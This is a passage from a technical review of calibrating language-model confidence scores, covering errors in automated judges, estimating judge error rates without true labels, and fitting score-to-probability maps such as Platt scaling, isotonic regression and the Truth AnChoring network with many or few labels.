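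Ilia and Aziz measured the combined effect of both kinds of error on real answers. They took 100 questions from TriviaQA and 200 from AmbigQA, half of them ambiguous, and collected answers from Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-0.5B. One of them labelled all 1,200 answers by hand. They computed the AUC of seven uncertainty scores (sequence probability with and without length normalisation, entropy, semantic entropy, semantic confidence, P(True) and stated confidence) with the human labels and with each automated judge's labels. Semantic confidence is the share of sampled answers that do not contradict the one being scored. The table averages their results over the twelve combinations of model and question set, or eleven for the medium judges. Good judges have an F1 above 0.7 against the human labels, and bad ones below 0.3.

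| Score, ranked by human labels | AUC, human labels | Change, good judges | Change, medium judges | Change, bad judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of seven | 0.78 | −0.04 | −0.09 | −0.12 |
| Fourth | 0.67 | −0.03 | −0.02 | +0.06 |
| Worst of seven | 0.58 | 0.00 | +0.04 | +0.12 |

Judge errors distort the measured performance of informative scores the most, making them look worse than they are. On ambiguous questions, P(True) was the best score for Llama-3.1-8B, with an AUC of 0.79. With labels from bad judges, its AUC averaged 0.42 and it usually ranked sixth or seventh.

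Some of this is arithmetic, because constant error rates shrink an AUC's distance from 0.5 by a constant factor, which lowers an AUC of 0.78 more than one of 0.58. But constant error rates would also pull the worst scores toward 0.5, so they cannot explain the bottom row. For Qwen2.5-7B on TriviaQA, the AUC of entropy rises from 0.67 with human labels to 0.96 with bad judges. Chance may contribute, since a bad judge can mark very few of 100 answers as correct, but a rise of that size suggests that the judges' errors correlate with the score.

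Even among good judges, F1 was a weak predictor of which ones would rank the seven scores as people did. To find out why, Ilia and Aziz converted every score to a common probability scale with a logistic regression, then plotted where each judge's false positives and false negatives fell on it. A false positive with high confidence makes a score look better than it is, because a confident wrong answer is counted as correct. A false negative with high confidence makes the score look worse. Each mislabelled answer also affects many comparisons, since AUC pairs every answer labelled correct with every answer labelled wrong. For Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA, ROUGE-L with a threshold of 0.1 and GPT-5.4-mini had similar F1, but ROUGE-L's errors seemed to hurt stated confidence more, while GPT-5.4-mini's seemed to hurt sequence probability more.

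These last comparisons are suggestive at best because they come from reading scatter plots of 100 answers, and the whole study covers only short answers from four small models. Even so, the study seems right to advise testing a judge on the scores and questions at hand, since a judge that worked in another paper may not be suitable.

### Averaging over several judges

Ielanskyi and colleagues propose computing the AUC separately with several language-model judges and prompts, then averaging the results. The standard deviation of the estimated AUC reached 0.04 with a single judge, and using four judges roughly halved it. Averaging also leaves less room for cherry-picking. When the researchers compared 14 uncertainty methods, the lowest token log-probability in an answer ranked in the top three in 12.5% of cases under the averaged judges, but in 50% when they chose the judge most favourable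 to it. Choosing the most favourable judge for answer length raised its figure from 31% to 56%.

Averaging several judges' labels makes the result more stable, but it can still be wrong. If four judges all accept the same wrong answers, averaging won't correct the error. In *LLMs Judging LLMs*, Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2026) separate sampling error from uncertainty about the judges' quality. Having the judges label more answers reduces only the sampling error.

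### Estimating error rates without any true labels

If nobody has labelled any answers by hand, a single judge's labels are not enough to determine its error rates. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (Hanada and Futami, 2026) gives two situations that look identical from the judge's labels. In both, the score s is spread evenly between 0 and 1.

| a | b | True correctness rate m(s) | Judge's label rate | True calibration error |
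|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.25 + 0.5s | 0.35 + 0.3s | 0.125 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.3125 + 0.375s | 0.35 + 0.3s | 0.156 |

No number of labels from this judge would distinguish the two rows. The labels do show that accuracy rises with the score, provided the judge's error rates are constant and it does better than chance. Vossler and colleagues similarly prove that one imperfect judge with constant error rates can rank models correctly on a two-level scale, such as correct or wrong. With three or more levels, the order may be unrecoverable however many judges there are, which is a reason to ask for yes-or-no labels.

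A second judge adds information about agreement. Suppose the judges' errors are independent once the true label is fixed. Then the judges agree more often than chance only because both of them follow the truth, and the covariance of their labels is

$$\mathrm{Cov}(A_1, A_2) = \mu(1-\mu)(b_1-a_1)(b_2-a_2)$$

For a given μ, the covariance determines only the product of the two gaps. If μ is 0.5 and the covariance is 0.06, the gaps could be 0.6 and 0.4, or 0.8 and 0.3. In general, two judges provide only three independent frequencies for estimating five unknowns (the accuracy, plus two rates for each judge).

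Three judges give seven frequencies for seven unknowns. This is the model that Dawid and Skene published in 1979. Write C₁₂ for the covariance of judges 1 and 2, and T for the average of the product of all three labels after subtracting each judge's mean. Hanada and Futami show that

$$\frac{T^2}{C_{12}C_{13}C_{23}} = \frac{1}{\mu(1-\mu)} - 4, \qquad (b_1-a_1)^2 = \frac{C_{12}C_{13}}{C_{23}\,\mu(1-\mu)}$$

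Suppose C₁₂ = 0.1152, C₁₃ = 0.096, C₂₃ = 0.072 and T = −0.01152. The first equation gives μ(1 − μ) = 0.24, so the accuracy μ is either 0.4 or 0.6. If all three judges do better than chance, a negative T means μ is above 0.5, so μ = 0.6. The second equation gives a gap of 0.8 for judge 1. That judge's average label equals a₁ + 0.8μ, so we can solve for a₁ and then b₁.

The usual way to fit this model is expectation–maximisation. The algorithm starts from guessed error rates, computes the probability that each answer is correct given its labels, re-estimates the rates from those probabilities, and repeats. It can settle on a suboptimal solution, so it is worth running from several starting points.

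Two judges are enough if the answers fall into two groups with different accuracies. Hui and Walter showed this in 1980 for two medical tests used in two populations. Hanada and Futami form the groups by splitting the answers at a threshold on the score. Suppose judge 1 labels 74% of the high-scoring answers and 42% of the low-scoring ones correct. For judge 2 the figures are 68% and 44%, and both judges label 58% and 30% correct. These six numbers determine six unknowns, the two judges' error rates and the accuracy of each group:

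1. Between the groups, judge 1's rate changes by 0.32 and judge 2's by 0.24. Each change is that judge's gap times the same difference in accuracy, so judge 2's gap is 0.75 times judge 1's.
2. The covariance within the high-scoring group is 0.58 − 0.74 × 0.68 = 0.0768. In the low-scoring group it is 0.30 − 0.42 × 0.44 = 0.1152.
3. Dividing each covariance by 0.75 gives (q − a₁)(b₁ − q), where q is judge 1's rate in that group. The results are 0.1024 for q = 0.74 and 0.1536 for q = 0.42.
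4. Solving these two equations gives a₁ = 0.1 and b₁ = 0.9. The group accuracies are then 80% and 40%, and judge 2 has a₂ = 0.2 and b₂ = 0.8.

The method needs a score that separates right answers from wrong ones. If the score is uninformative, the groups have equal accuracy and step 1 divides zero by zero. The estimates become erratic well before the accuracies are equal. Each judge's error rates must also be the same in both groups, and a length bias can violate this condition.

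Independence between judges is the harder assumption to satisfy when the judges are language models, because they may share training data and misconceptions. Suppose three identical copies of a judge with a = 0.15 and b = 0.90 label answers from a language model with 60% accuracy. Their labels always agree, so the Dawid–Skene model fits them perfectly with a = 0 and b = 1, although 12% of the labels are wrong. Partly shared errors also bias the estimates. Suppose instead that three judges with those same error rates err independently, except that a common misconception makes all of them accept the same tenth of the wrong answers. The Dawid–Skene model then treats most of those answers as correct and estimates a at about 0.06 and the accuracy at about 64%. Adding more judges with the same misconception would only reinforce the mistake.

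The labels may not reveal this. With three judges, or with two judges and two score groups, there are exactly as many frequencies as unknowns, so none are left to test the assumptions. Three judges and two score groups give fourteen frequencies for eight unknowns, so a poor fit can reveal some violations. A few human labels are a better test. If two judges each have a = 0.15 and err independently, the share of wrong answers accepted by both should be about 2%, or roughly two of the 80 in the first table. If both judges accepted eight of the 80, that would be clear evidence of shared errors.

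Choosing judges from different model families should reduce the overlap in their mistakes, though it can't remove mistakes caused by an incomplete reference list. Vossler and colleagues also keep judges from labelling answers by models in their own family, because a judge's error rates may change when it labels its own output. For their test with real human errors, Hanada and Futami used photographs that had each been classified by three people, and regrouped them as animals or vehicles. Error rates estimated from the responses alone gave calibration errors close to those from the reference labels. It is not yet known whether language-model judges err independently enough for the same to work on generated answers.

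## Choosing and fitting the map from score to probability

When labels are plentiful and correct, choosing a map means choosing which shapes it can take. A map with one or two parameters can take only a narrow range of shapes. One with thousands can fit almost any true correctness rate m(s), but it can also fit random variation in the calibration set. Most fitting procedures pick the parameters that minimise log loss on the calibration set.

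The hundred invented answers below have stated confidences as their raw scores. Models tend to state a few round numbers, so many answers tie.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10 | 2 | 20% |
| 80% | 20 | 10 | 50% |
| 90% | 40 | 18 | 45% |
| 95% | 30 | 21 | 70% |

The model is right 51 times, with an average stated confidence of 86.5%.

### Maps with one to three parameters

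The standard small maps work on log-odds. The function logit(s) = log(s/(1 − s)) converts a score s to log-odds, which are 0 at s = 50%, positive above it and negative below. The sigmoid σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns log-odds back into a probability.

| Map | Formula | Fitted parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | σ(logit(s)/T) | 1 |
| Platt scaling | σ(α·logit(s) + β) | 2 |
| Quadratic scaling | σ(γ·logit(s)² + α·logit(s) + β) | 3 |
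| Beta calibration | σ(a·log s − b·log(1 − s) + c) | 3 |

Temperature scaling with T above 1 pulls scores towards 50%, and T below 1 pushes them away from it. A score of 50% stays unchanged, and no score can cross it. Log loss is convex in 1/T, so a bisection search can find the best value. On the hundred answers, the best T is about 10, which puts all the predictions between 51% and 57%. The answers with 20% accuracy get 51% because their original scores are above 50%.

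With several answer options, temperature scaling divides the log-probability of every option by T and then renormalises (Jin, Wang and colleagues, *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, 2026). The top option's new probability therefore also depends on how the remaining probability is split among the other options. Suppose the top option has 99.9%. A temperature of 5 lowers it to 80% if one other option holds the remaining 0.1%, but to 39% if ten options share the remainder equally. Temperature scaling can therefore separate answers that have the same top probability, while a map that uses only the top probability can't. In a real case from *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026), the median confidence on one group of decisions was 0.999, and temperature scaling spread the middle 80% of those confidences between 0.41 and 0.93.

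Platt scaling adds an intercept, so it can move the whole set of predictions up or down. It also works on scores that are not probabilities, such as entropy, if one replaces logit(s) with s. Its S-shape is exactly right in one simple case. Suppose the scores of correct and wrong answers follow normal distributions with means u₁ and u₀ and the same variance v. If μ is the overall accuracy, Bayes' rule gives

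$$\log\frac{m(s)}{1-m(s)} = \log\frac{\mu}{1-\mu} + \frac{(s-u_0)^2-(s-u_1)^2}{2v}$$

The s² terms cancel, leaving a straight line in s with slope (u₁ − u₀)/v. If the variances differ, an s² term remains, and quadratic scaling has a parameter for it.

Fitting Platt scaling by hand takes two Newton steps here. With x = logit(s), the four stated confidences become 0.41, 1.39, 2.20 and 2.94. At the best fit, the predictions must add up to the number of correct answers, 51, and the predictions multiplied by their x values must add up to the sum of x over the correct answers, 116.06.

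1. Start from the base-rate predictor, with α = 0 and β = log(51/49) = 0.04. Every prediction is 51%. The first sum is right, but the second is 106.08, which is 9.98 too low.
2. Divide 9.98 by the sum of p(1 − p)(x − x̄)² over all answers, where p = 0.51 and x̄ = 2.08 is the average x. That sum is 15.15, so α rises to 0.66. Lowering β by 0.66 × 2.08, to −1.33, keeps the average log-odds where it was.
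3. Recompute the predictions and repeat, now correcting both sums together. This gives α = 0.70 and β = −1.42, and further steps do not change the second decimal.

The fitted map turns 60, 80, 90 and 95% into 24, 39, 53 and 65%.

Platt scaling can fit a reversed score, where higher values mean lower accuracy, by making α negative. A rising curve cannot level off below 100%, so if accuracy stays at 70% for all the highest scores, the curve will overshoot somewhere. The curve also cannot rise and then fall. A stated confidence of 100% has infinite log-odds. Clipping it to 99.9999% gives x = 13.8, compared with 2.9 for 95%, and a handful of such answers can determine the slope. Clipping to 99% gives x = 4.6.

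Beta calibration lets the curve bend differently at its two ends. Its form follows from modelling the scores of right and wrong answers with beta distributions. Setting a = b recovers Platt scaling, and a = b = 1 with c = 0 leaves every score unchanged. The usual version keeps a and b non-negative so that the map never decreases, which means a score that tends to be higher for wrong answers gets a flat map. Scores outside 0 to 1 need rescaling first, and the clipping problem remains.

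### Binning, isotonic regression and ties

Histogram binning divides the scores into bins and replaces each score with its bin's accuracy, so it has one parameter per bin. The bins can have equal width or hold equal numbers of answers. The method can approximate any shape, including a reversal or a hump, but only in steps, so two close scores on either side of a bin edge can get very different probabilities. Accuracy estimates are noisy in small bins. A bin of ten answers with 50% accuracy has a standard error of 16 percentage points. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* therefore requires at least ten answers per bin.

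Tied scores limit the number of bins. Ten equal-count bins on the hundred answers merge into four, one for each stated confidence, so the map returns the accuracy column. It assigns a higher probability to answers with 80% stated confidence than to those with 90%, although the 5-point difference is well within the noise.

Isotonic regression finds the non-decreasing step function with the lowest Brier score on the calibration set. Its standard algorithm, pool-adjacent-violators, starts with each distinct score's accuracy and merges neighbours that are in the wrong order:

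1. Average the labels at each score, in order, to get 20, 50, 45 and 70%.
2. The drop from 50 to 45% violates the order, so merge those two groups. Together they have 28 correct answers out of 60, or 47%.
3. The sequence 20, 47, 70% now rises throughout, so stop.

Averaging the ties first is essential because a program that processed the forty answers at 90% one by one, with the 22 wrong ones first, would find no violation among them and would assign probabilities of both 0 and 1 to the same score.

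Isotonic regression has one parameter for each block left after merging, so the data determine the number of parameters. It can fit any rising curve, but the direction must be set in advance. If the score is fully reversed, it merges all the answers into one block and gives them all the base rate. The probabilities in its end blocks are often too extreme. On the ten answers from the first worked example, it gives the top three a probability of 100% and the bottom two 0%. A single later wrong answer given 100%, or correct answer given 0%, would make the log loss infinite. Centred isotonic regression removes most of the flat stretches by placing each block's accuracy at the block's average score and connecting these points with straight lines.

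| Stated confidence | Accuracy | Temperature | Platt | Isotonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20% | 51% | 24% | 20% |
| 80% | 50% | 53% | 39% | 47% |
| 90% | 45% | 55% | 53% | 47% |
| 95% | 70% | 57% | 65% | 70% |
| Brier score | | 0.247 | 0.234 | 0.228 |

The raw confidences have a Brier score of 0.362 and the base-rate predictor has 0.250, so temperature scaling removes most of the error but is barely better than a constant. Isotonic regression's lower score is weak evidence that it is the better map, because no other non-decreasing map can have a lower Brier score on the data used to fit it. Each of the three maps gives all forty answers at 90% the same probability. If a model stated only 90 or 95, any map of that score would have at most two outputs, and better ranking would require a finer score or a second score.

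### How the standard maps compare

*CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent comparison, covers tabular data and images but no language models. It fitted dozens of maps in nearly 2,000 experiments and ranked them by their effect on the test-set Brier score. On yes-or-no problems, quadratic scaling, Platt scaling on log-odds and beta calibration had the best average results, followed by a smoothing spline. Binning methods did well on ECE but often made the Brier score worse. Centred isotonic regression beat the ordinary version. On the classical tabular models, which were already fairly well calibrated, the best map won only about 60% of its comparisons with other methods, while leaving the probabilities unchanged won about 50%. Applying Platt scaling to the probabilities instead of the log-odds, as a common software package does, made these models worse.

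*Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) applied four of the maps to stated confidences, fitting each on half of the answers and testing it on the other half. Its ECE results show the limits of temperature scaling.

| Model and questions | Raw | Temperature | Platt | Isotonic | Histogram |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, PopQA | 0.568 | 0.302 | 0.008 | 0.075 | 0.147 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, NQ-Open | 0.555 | 0.304 | 0.016 | 0.054 | 0.033 |
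| Llama-3.2-3B, MMLU | 0.176 | 0.021 | 0.026 | 0.078 | 0.232 |

Predicting 50% for every answer when 20% are correct gives an ECE of 0.30. Something similar probably happened in the first two rows, where small models answered open-ended trivia. On MMLU, temperature scaling worked as well as Platt scaling, and histogram binning made calibration worse. However, the comparison includes only ECE, and always predicting the base rate might also have given an ECE close to zero.

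*Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026) illustrates this problem on nine datasets. Platt scaling and beta calibration reduced its version of ECE to below 0.03, in many cases from above 0.40, but their outputs collapsed into a narrow range near the base rate and their Brier scores stayed high. The paper concludes that these maps merely optimise ECE. A likelier explanation is that the stated confidences carried little information about correctness, so neither map could do much better than predict the base rate. Temperature scaling kept a wider spread of outputs, but this isn't evidence of extra information, because the method has no intercept to shift its outputs to the base rate.

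Larger models also benefit from these maps. *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity* (Nikas, Subramani and Mueller, 2026) fitted temperature, Platt, beta and isotonic maps to seven models, including Llama-3.3-70B, and all four substantially reduced that model's calibration error. The paper also tested whether other methods still helped once every version of a model had received the same post-hoc calibration. Steering, which adds a vector to the model's internal activations, sometimes improved a combined measure of calibration and usefulness for decisions, but it kept its gain after calibration on only one of the seven models. Fine-tuning often kept its gain. New confidence methods should therefore be compared with a calibrated baseline.

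### Truth AnChoring: a small network on the score

A neural network is the most flexible map of a single score in common use. Truth AnChoring, the method of Srey and colleagues, uses three hidden layers of 32 units each and has at least 2,200 parameters. Each hidden unit outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise, so the predicted log-odds are a chain of straight segments in s. The chain can rise, fall, level off or form a hump, but it can also bend to follow noise, so the usual risk is overfitting. *CalArena* did not report on this network, but it found that boosted decision trees, another general-purpose learner, mostly did worse than dedicated maps. Making the trees smaller and forcing their output to rise with the score both helped.

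Let p_i be the predicted probability for answer i and z_i its log-odds. Truth AnChoring minimises the log loss, which machine-learning papers call cross-entropy, plus a ranking loss:

$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\bigl[C_i\log p_i+(1-C_i)\log(1-p_i)\bigr]+\frac{\phi}{|\mathcal{P}|}\sum_{(i,j)\in\mathcal{P}}\log\bigl(1+e^{-(z_i-z_j)}\bigr)$$

The second sum runs over 𝒫, the set of all pairs of a correct answer i and a wrong answer j. It falls as the correct answer's log-odds rise above the wrong answer's. The weight φ is 1 by default. Training uses the Adam optimiser with a learning rate of 0.01 and stops early based on the AUC on separate validation answers.

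The table shows the published results averaged over ten raw scores, with training on all available labels. ECE and AUC are on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Model | TriviaQA: ECE | AUC change | SciQ: ECE | AUC change | PopQA: ECE | AUC change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 41.2 → 6.5 | +3.2 | 38.6 → 4.8 | +5.9 | 52.4 → 6.3 | +13.6 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 27.1 → 9.6 | +3.2 | 33.1 → 6.4 | +5.5 | 35.3 → 13.8 | +2.7 |
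| Gemma-2-9B | 24.7 → 5.6 | +4.5 | 27.4 → 4.6 | +1.5 | 56.9 → 6.5 | +18.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 36.8 → 10.1 | +3.7 | 40.2 → 9.3 | +1.8 | 50.2 → 8.0 | +6.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28.1 → 6.4 | +3.8 | 37.7 → 5.9 | +5.3 | 37.2 → 9.9 | +3.8 |

ECE fell in all fifteen averages, and from 37.8 to 7.6 overall. Much of the gain in AUC came from reversed scores, especially on PopQA. The method also lowered Gemma-2-9B's average ECE from 14.2 to 4.0 on commonsense questions and from 23.1 to 5.6 on medical questions.

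In a five-seed check on Ministral-3-8B, Srey and colleagues found that ECE fell by an average of 19.4 points on TriviaQA, 25.7 on SciQ and 18.8 on PopQA, with standard deviations of 1.2, 1.4 and 2.8. These deviations reflect only the randomness of training, not how much the results would vary with a different sample of questions.

### What the ECE reductions are measured against

The "before" figures are hard to interpret because most of the ten scores are not probabilities and must be rescaled to between 0 and 1 before an ECE can be computed. Min–max rescaling, a common choice, maps the lowest score in the dataset to 0 and the highest to 1. Suppose a model is 60% accurate and nearly all its answers have an entropy close to 0.5, with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 2. Subtracting the rescaled entropy from 1 gives those answers a confidence of 0.75, so the ECE is about 0.15. Adding one answer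 with an entropy of 5 would raise their confidence to 0.90 and the ECE to about 0.30. Using e^(−entropy) instead gives a confidence of 0.61 and an ECE of about 0.01. The model and its ranking of the original answers are the same in all three cases. *UMPIRE* (Lau, Dao and colleagues, 2026) therefore describes a rescaled score as a proxy for the probability of error and suggests Platt scaling once some labels exist.

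The "after" figures do not have this problem, but they need to be compared with suitable baselines. Srey and colleagues list the ten raw scores and one other correction method, CUE, as baselines. They do not include Platt scaling, isotonic regression or the base-rate predictor, although they acknowledge that a useless score can have an ECE of zero. With 1,000 calibration answers, 1,000 test answers and 50% accuracy, the base-rate predictor would typically have an ECE of about 2 points, well below Truth AnChoring's average of 7.6. Truth AnChoring may still be much more useful, because it ranks answers far better than a predictor that gives every answer the same probability. A Brier score or log loss for each would show whether it is.

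### Where Truth AnChoring made ECE worse

ECE rose in 8 of the 150 combinations of score, model and dataset. The two largest increases were on PopQA, from 8.2 to 30.1 for Llama-3.2-3B's stated confidence and from 18.8 to 28.4 for Ministral-3-8B's energy score, which is computed from the model's outputs before they are converted to probabilities. Both scores separate correct from incorrect answers very well, with AUCs of 95 and 88. Llama's stated confidence on PopQA can evidently be mapped to well-calibrated probabilities, since Platt scaling brought its ECE to 0.8 on the same scale in *Wired for Overconfidence*. The two experiments are not directly comparable, however, because the raw ECE in that paper was 57.

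Srey and colleagues suspect the ranking loss. When they varied its weight, the results were unstable, particularly for ECE. They argue that pushing pairs of answers apart can distort the probabilities that cross-entropy has learned. One reason is that the ranking loss depends only on differences in log-odds, so only cross-entropy sets the overall level of the probabilities. For example, predictions of 80% and 40% have about the same ranking loss as predictions of 92% and 64%, because the difference in log-odds is about the same. Also, if almost every correct answer in the calibration set outscores almost every wrong one, the ranking loss keeps falling as the gaps widen, which drives the probabilities towards 0 and 1.

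However, with unlimited data and no restriction on the map's shape, the calibrated map minimises both losses. For any two scores s and t, pairs with the correct answer at s and the wrong one at t occur in proportion to m(s)(1 − m(t)), and the opposite pairs in proportion to m(t)(1 − m(s)). The ranking loss is lowest when z(s) − z(t) equals the log of the ratio of these two quantities, which is the difference between the true log-odds at s and t. Any distortion must therefore come from limited data, limited flexibility or incomplete training.

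The published results suggest that training was incomplete. A strictly increasing map leaves AUC unchanged, so once the network has learned any increasing curve for a well-behaved score, the validation AUC may stop improving. Training can then stop while the probabilities are still wrong. An untrained network predicts roughly 50% for every answer. If 20% of the answers are correct and the predictions have barely moved, the ECE is about 30 percentage points.

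Of the 150 combinations, 37 ended with the same AUC they started with, to two decimals. Their ECE after training averages 14.4, against 5.4 for the other 113, and they include eight of the nine combinations that ended with an ECE above 20. This is only a correlation, and the 37 mostly involve scores with a high AUC, which might be harder to calibrate for some other reason. Still, stopping on validation log loss would avoid the risk without requiring more labels, and a test with φ = 0 under that rule would separate the effect of the ranking loss from that of early stopping.

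### Correctors that also read the text

CUE, which Li, Long and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Towards Harmonized Uncertainty Estimation for Large Language Models*, adds information from the question to the raw score. They turned to the text after finding that a weighted combination of two existing scores improved AUC by at most 0.01 over the better one. (Del and colleagues saw larger gains on reasoning models.)

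CUE has three steps:

1. Collect the model's answers to questions from one field and label each one right or wrong. For TriviaQA, Li and colleagues used 5,000 questions.
2. Train a small text classifier, such as RoBERTa or DeBERTa, to predict from the question alone whether the model will answer it wrongly. These classifiers have upwards of a hundred million parameters, nearly all of them already set by pre-training.
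3. Rescale the raw uncertainty to the range from 0 to 1 by min–max, then take a weighted average, w·U + (1 − w)·R, where U is the rescaled uncertainty and R is the classifier's predicted chance of an error. A grid search on development questions chooses w.

The classifier can learn that a model is weak on a subject such as organic chemistry and lower the model's confidence there, even when the raw score is high. It cannot distinguish a right answer from a wrong one to the same question, because its input does not include the answer. It will probably fail most often on new subjects, where the patterns it has learned no longer hold.

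Srey and colleagues compared the two methods on Ministral-3-8B, averaging over the ten scores and three datasets:

| | ECE change | AUC change |
|---|---|---|
| Truth AnChoring | −21.9 | +3.8 |
| CUE | −14.0 | +7.3 |

CUE improves AUC more because the question contains information that the score lacks. Its smaller reduction in ECE probably has more to do with step 3 than with the text. The classifier is trained to output a probability, but the rescaled raw score is not a probability, and choosing a single weight generally cannot make their average calibrated. Fitting Platt scaling to the final average would probably remove much of the remaining calibration error, and it would preserve the AUC gain if the slope is positive. The comparison therefore doesn't show that a corrector that reads the text has to be worse calibrated.

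Local Platt scaling uses the text in a simpler way. *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) clusters samples by their embeddings, fits a separate Platt map in each cluster, and applies to each new sample the map for its cluster. Each map has only two parameters, but together they can correct overconfidence in one cluster and underconfidence in another, and can change how samples from different clusters rank against each other. In tests with 14 models, local maps calibrated scores better than one shared map on code refinement, where the model revises code in response to a reviewer's comments. The advantage was smaller for repairing bugs and security flaws.

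The lowest token probability in the revised code gave the best calibration across all three tasks, better than averages over the whole text. Most tokens in a revision are copied or routine, so an average can stay high even when the model is uncertain about the one edit that decides whether the program works. Local maps also divide the labels among clusters, so if 1,000 calibration answers are split evenly into ten clusters, each map is fitted to only 100.

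## Fitting the map with few labelled questions

A handful of labels gives a rough estimate of how often a model is right, even when there are too few to show how accuracy varies with the score. The base-rate predictor assigns this estimate to every answer as its confidence, so any map fitted on few labels should have to beat it.

Suppose K of n labelled answers are correct and the model's true accuracy is μ. The base-rate predictor gives every answer the probability K/n. All its predictions land in one bin, so its ECE on a large test set is |K/n − μ|. With eight labels and μ = 0.5, K is exactly 4 in only 27% of samples. Averaged over the binomial distribution, K misses 4 by 1.09, and 1.09/8 is an ECE of 13.7 points. For any even n at 50% accuracy,

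$$\mathbb{E}\left|\frac{K}{n}-\frac12\right| = \frac{1}{2^{\,n+1}}\binom{n}{n/2} \approx \frac{0.40}{\sqrt n}$$

For a model with accuracy μ and n labels, the expected ECE is about 0.80·√(μ(1 − μ)/n). At 50% accuracy, which is close to the worst case, this is 7.0 points with 32 labels and 3.5 with 128. At 80% accuracy, it is 5.6 points with 32 labels.

### Truth AnChoring with 8 to 128 labels

Srey and colleagues trained their small network on as few as eight labelled answers from Ministral-3-8B and reported the changes in ECE and AUC, averaged over ten raw scores. The raw scores have an average ECE of 27.1 on TriviaQA and 33.1 on SciQ, and adding the reported changes to these averages gives the ECE after training. The base-rate column uses the formula above at 50% accuracy.

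| Labels | Base rate: ECE | TriviaQA: ECE | AUC change | SciQ: ECE | AUC change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 13.7 | 14.8 | −7.4 | 14.4 | +2.0 |
| 16 | 9.8 | 14.6 | −2.7 | 13.8 | −0.4 |
| 32 | 7.0 | 14.3 | −0.8 | 11.1 | −0.8 |
| 64 | 5.0 | 14.3 | −0.4 | 10.3 | +4.7 |
| 128 | 3.5 | 11.0 | −1.0 | 14.6 | +4.9 |
| All | – | 9.6 | +3.2 | 6.4 | +5.5 |

With eight labels, Truth AnChoring lowers ECE on TriviaQA by 12.3 points. Ignoring all ten scores and predicting the accuracy among eight labelled answers for every question would lower it by about 13.4. On SciQ the reductions are 18.7 and 19.5. This comparison is a calculation rather than an experiment, but it shows that a lower ECE alone does not mean the map learned anything from the score.

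Part of the gap at 64 and 128 labels arises because varied predictions fill several bins, and ECE adds up the chance differences between confidence and accuracy in each one. This adds perhaps 3 or 4 points if 1,000 test answers are spread evenly over ten bins. Much of the gap on TriviaQA remains unexplained. Sampling error should halve between 8 and 32 labels, but ECE on TriviaQA barely changes. Incomplete training, which the full-label results also suggest, would produce this pattern.

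AUC is better evidence of whether the maps used the score. On TriviaQA, the average AUC fell below that of the raw scores at every label count up to 128. A strictly increasing map cannot lower AUC, so some of the fitted curves must have been flat or decreasing over at least part of their range. Fully reversing one score with an AUC of 87 would lower its AUC by 74 points, which could explain the whole average drop of 7.4 points with eight labels. The results look better on SciQ, where 64 labels recover 4.7 of the 5.5 points gained with all labels. Most of that 5.5-point gain comes from correcting two reversed scores.

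On PopQA, the AUC changes by −0.1, −6.1, −2.6 and +0.3 with 16, 32, 64 and 128 labels. The published change for eight labels, −51.3, is extreme enough to need confirmation. It would lower the average AUC from 77.2 to 25.9, close to the 22.8 that would result from reversing all ten scores. An unlucky sample of eight answers, shared by all ten scores, could conceivably explain this, but so could a misprint.

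The label counts may also be too low, because the validation answers used to decide when to stop training Truth AnChoring need labels too. Srey and colleagues do not say whether the 8 to 128 labels include these. If they do, a validation set of four correct and four wrong answers gives an AUC with a standard error of about 20 points, which is far too noisy for choosing a stopping point. If they don't, the method had more labels than the table lists, and a fair comparison would let the base-rate predictor and Platt scaling use the extra labels as well.

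Research on text classification with few clean labels has had the same problem of not counting all the labels used. Weakly supervised methods train on cheap, noisy labels but often use a small clean validation set to choose their settings. Simply fine-tuning on that validation set usually gives a better classifier than these methods.

### What an extra parameter costs

A map's error has two parts. Bias is the error that would remain with unlimited labels, because the map cannot take the shape of the true correctness rate m(s). Variance is the error that comes from having fitted one particular sample. More parameters reduce bias and increase variance. For a map with k parameters, fitted by minimising log loss on n labels, a standard large-sample approximation is

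$$\text{excess log loss} \approx \text{bias} + \frac{k}{2n}$$

where the excess is measured against m(s) itself. The base-rate predictor has one parameter, and its bias is the mutual information I. Platt scaling has two. If its S-shape is right, its bias is zero, so it should beat the base rate on average once n exceeds 1/(2I).

Temperature scaling also has one parameter, so it is no more stable than the base-rate predictor. It differs in assuming that the raw scores are wrong only in being too extreme or not extreme enough.

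The table gives the chance of a reversed map when the scores of correct and wrong answers follow normal distributions with equal variance and half of the answers are correct. Platt scaling is exactly right under these assumptions. The map is reversed when its fitted slope is negative, which happens whenever the wrong answers in the sample have a higher average score than the correct ones.

| True AUC | Information, nats | Platt breaks even at | Reversed map, 8 labels | Reversed map, 32 labels | Reversed map, 128 labels |
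|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.016 | 32 labels | 31% | 16% | 2% |
| 0.70 | 0.064 | 8 labels | 15% | 2% | under 0.1% |
| 0.80 | 0.15 | 3 labels | 5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

The break-even points of 3 and 8 are too low, because the approximation fails for such small samples. Even a useless score perfectly separates four correct answers from four wrong ones in one sample out of 35. Minimising log loss then drives the slope to infinity, and every probability becomes 0 or 1. The reversal rates don't depend on the approximation and are reason enough not to trust an unrestricted slope fitted on eight labels.

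The formula also fails for Truth AnChoring's network. With 2,200 parameters and 128 labels, it would give an excess log loss of 8.6 nats, although always reporting 50% gives a log loss of only 0.69 nats. Early stopping keeps the weights near their starting values, so the network behaves as if it had far fewer parameters. The effective number depends on when training stops, and that stopping point is noisy when the validation set is small.

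### How many labels each map needs

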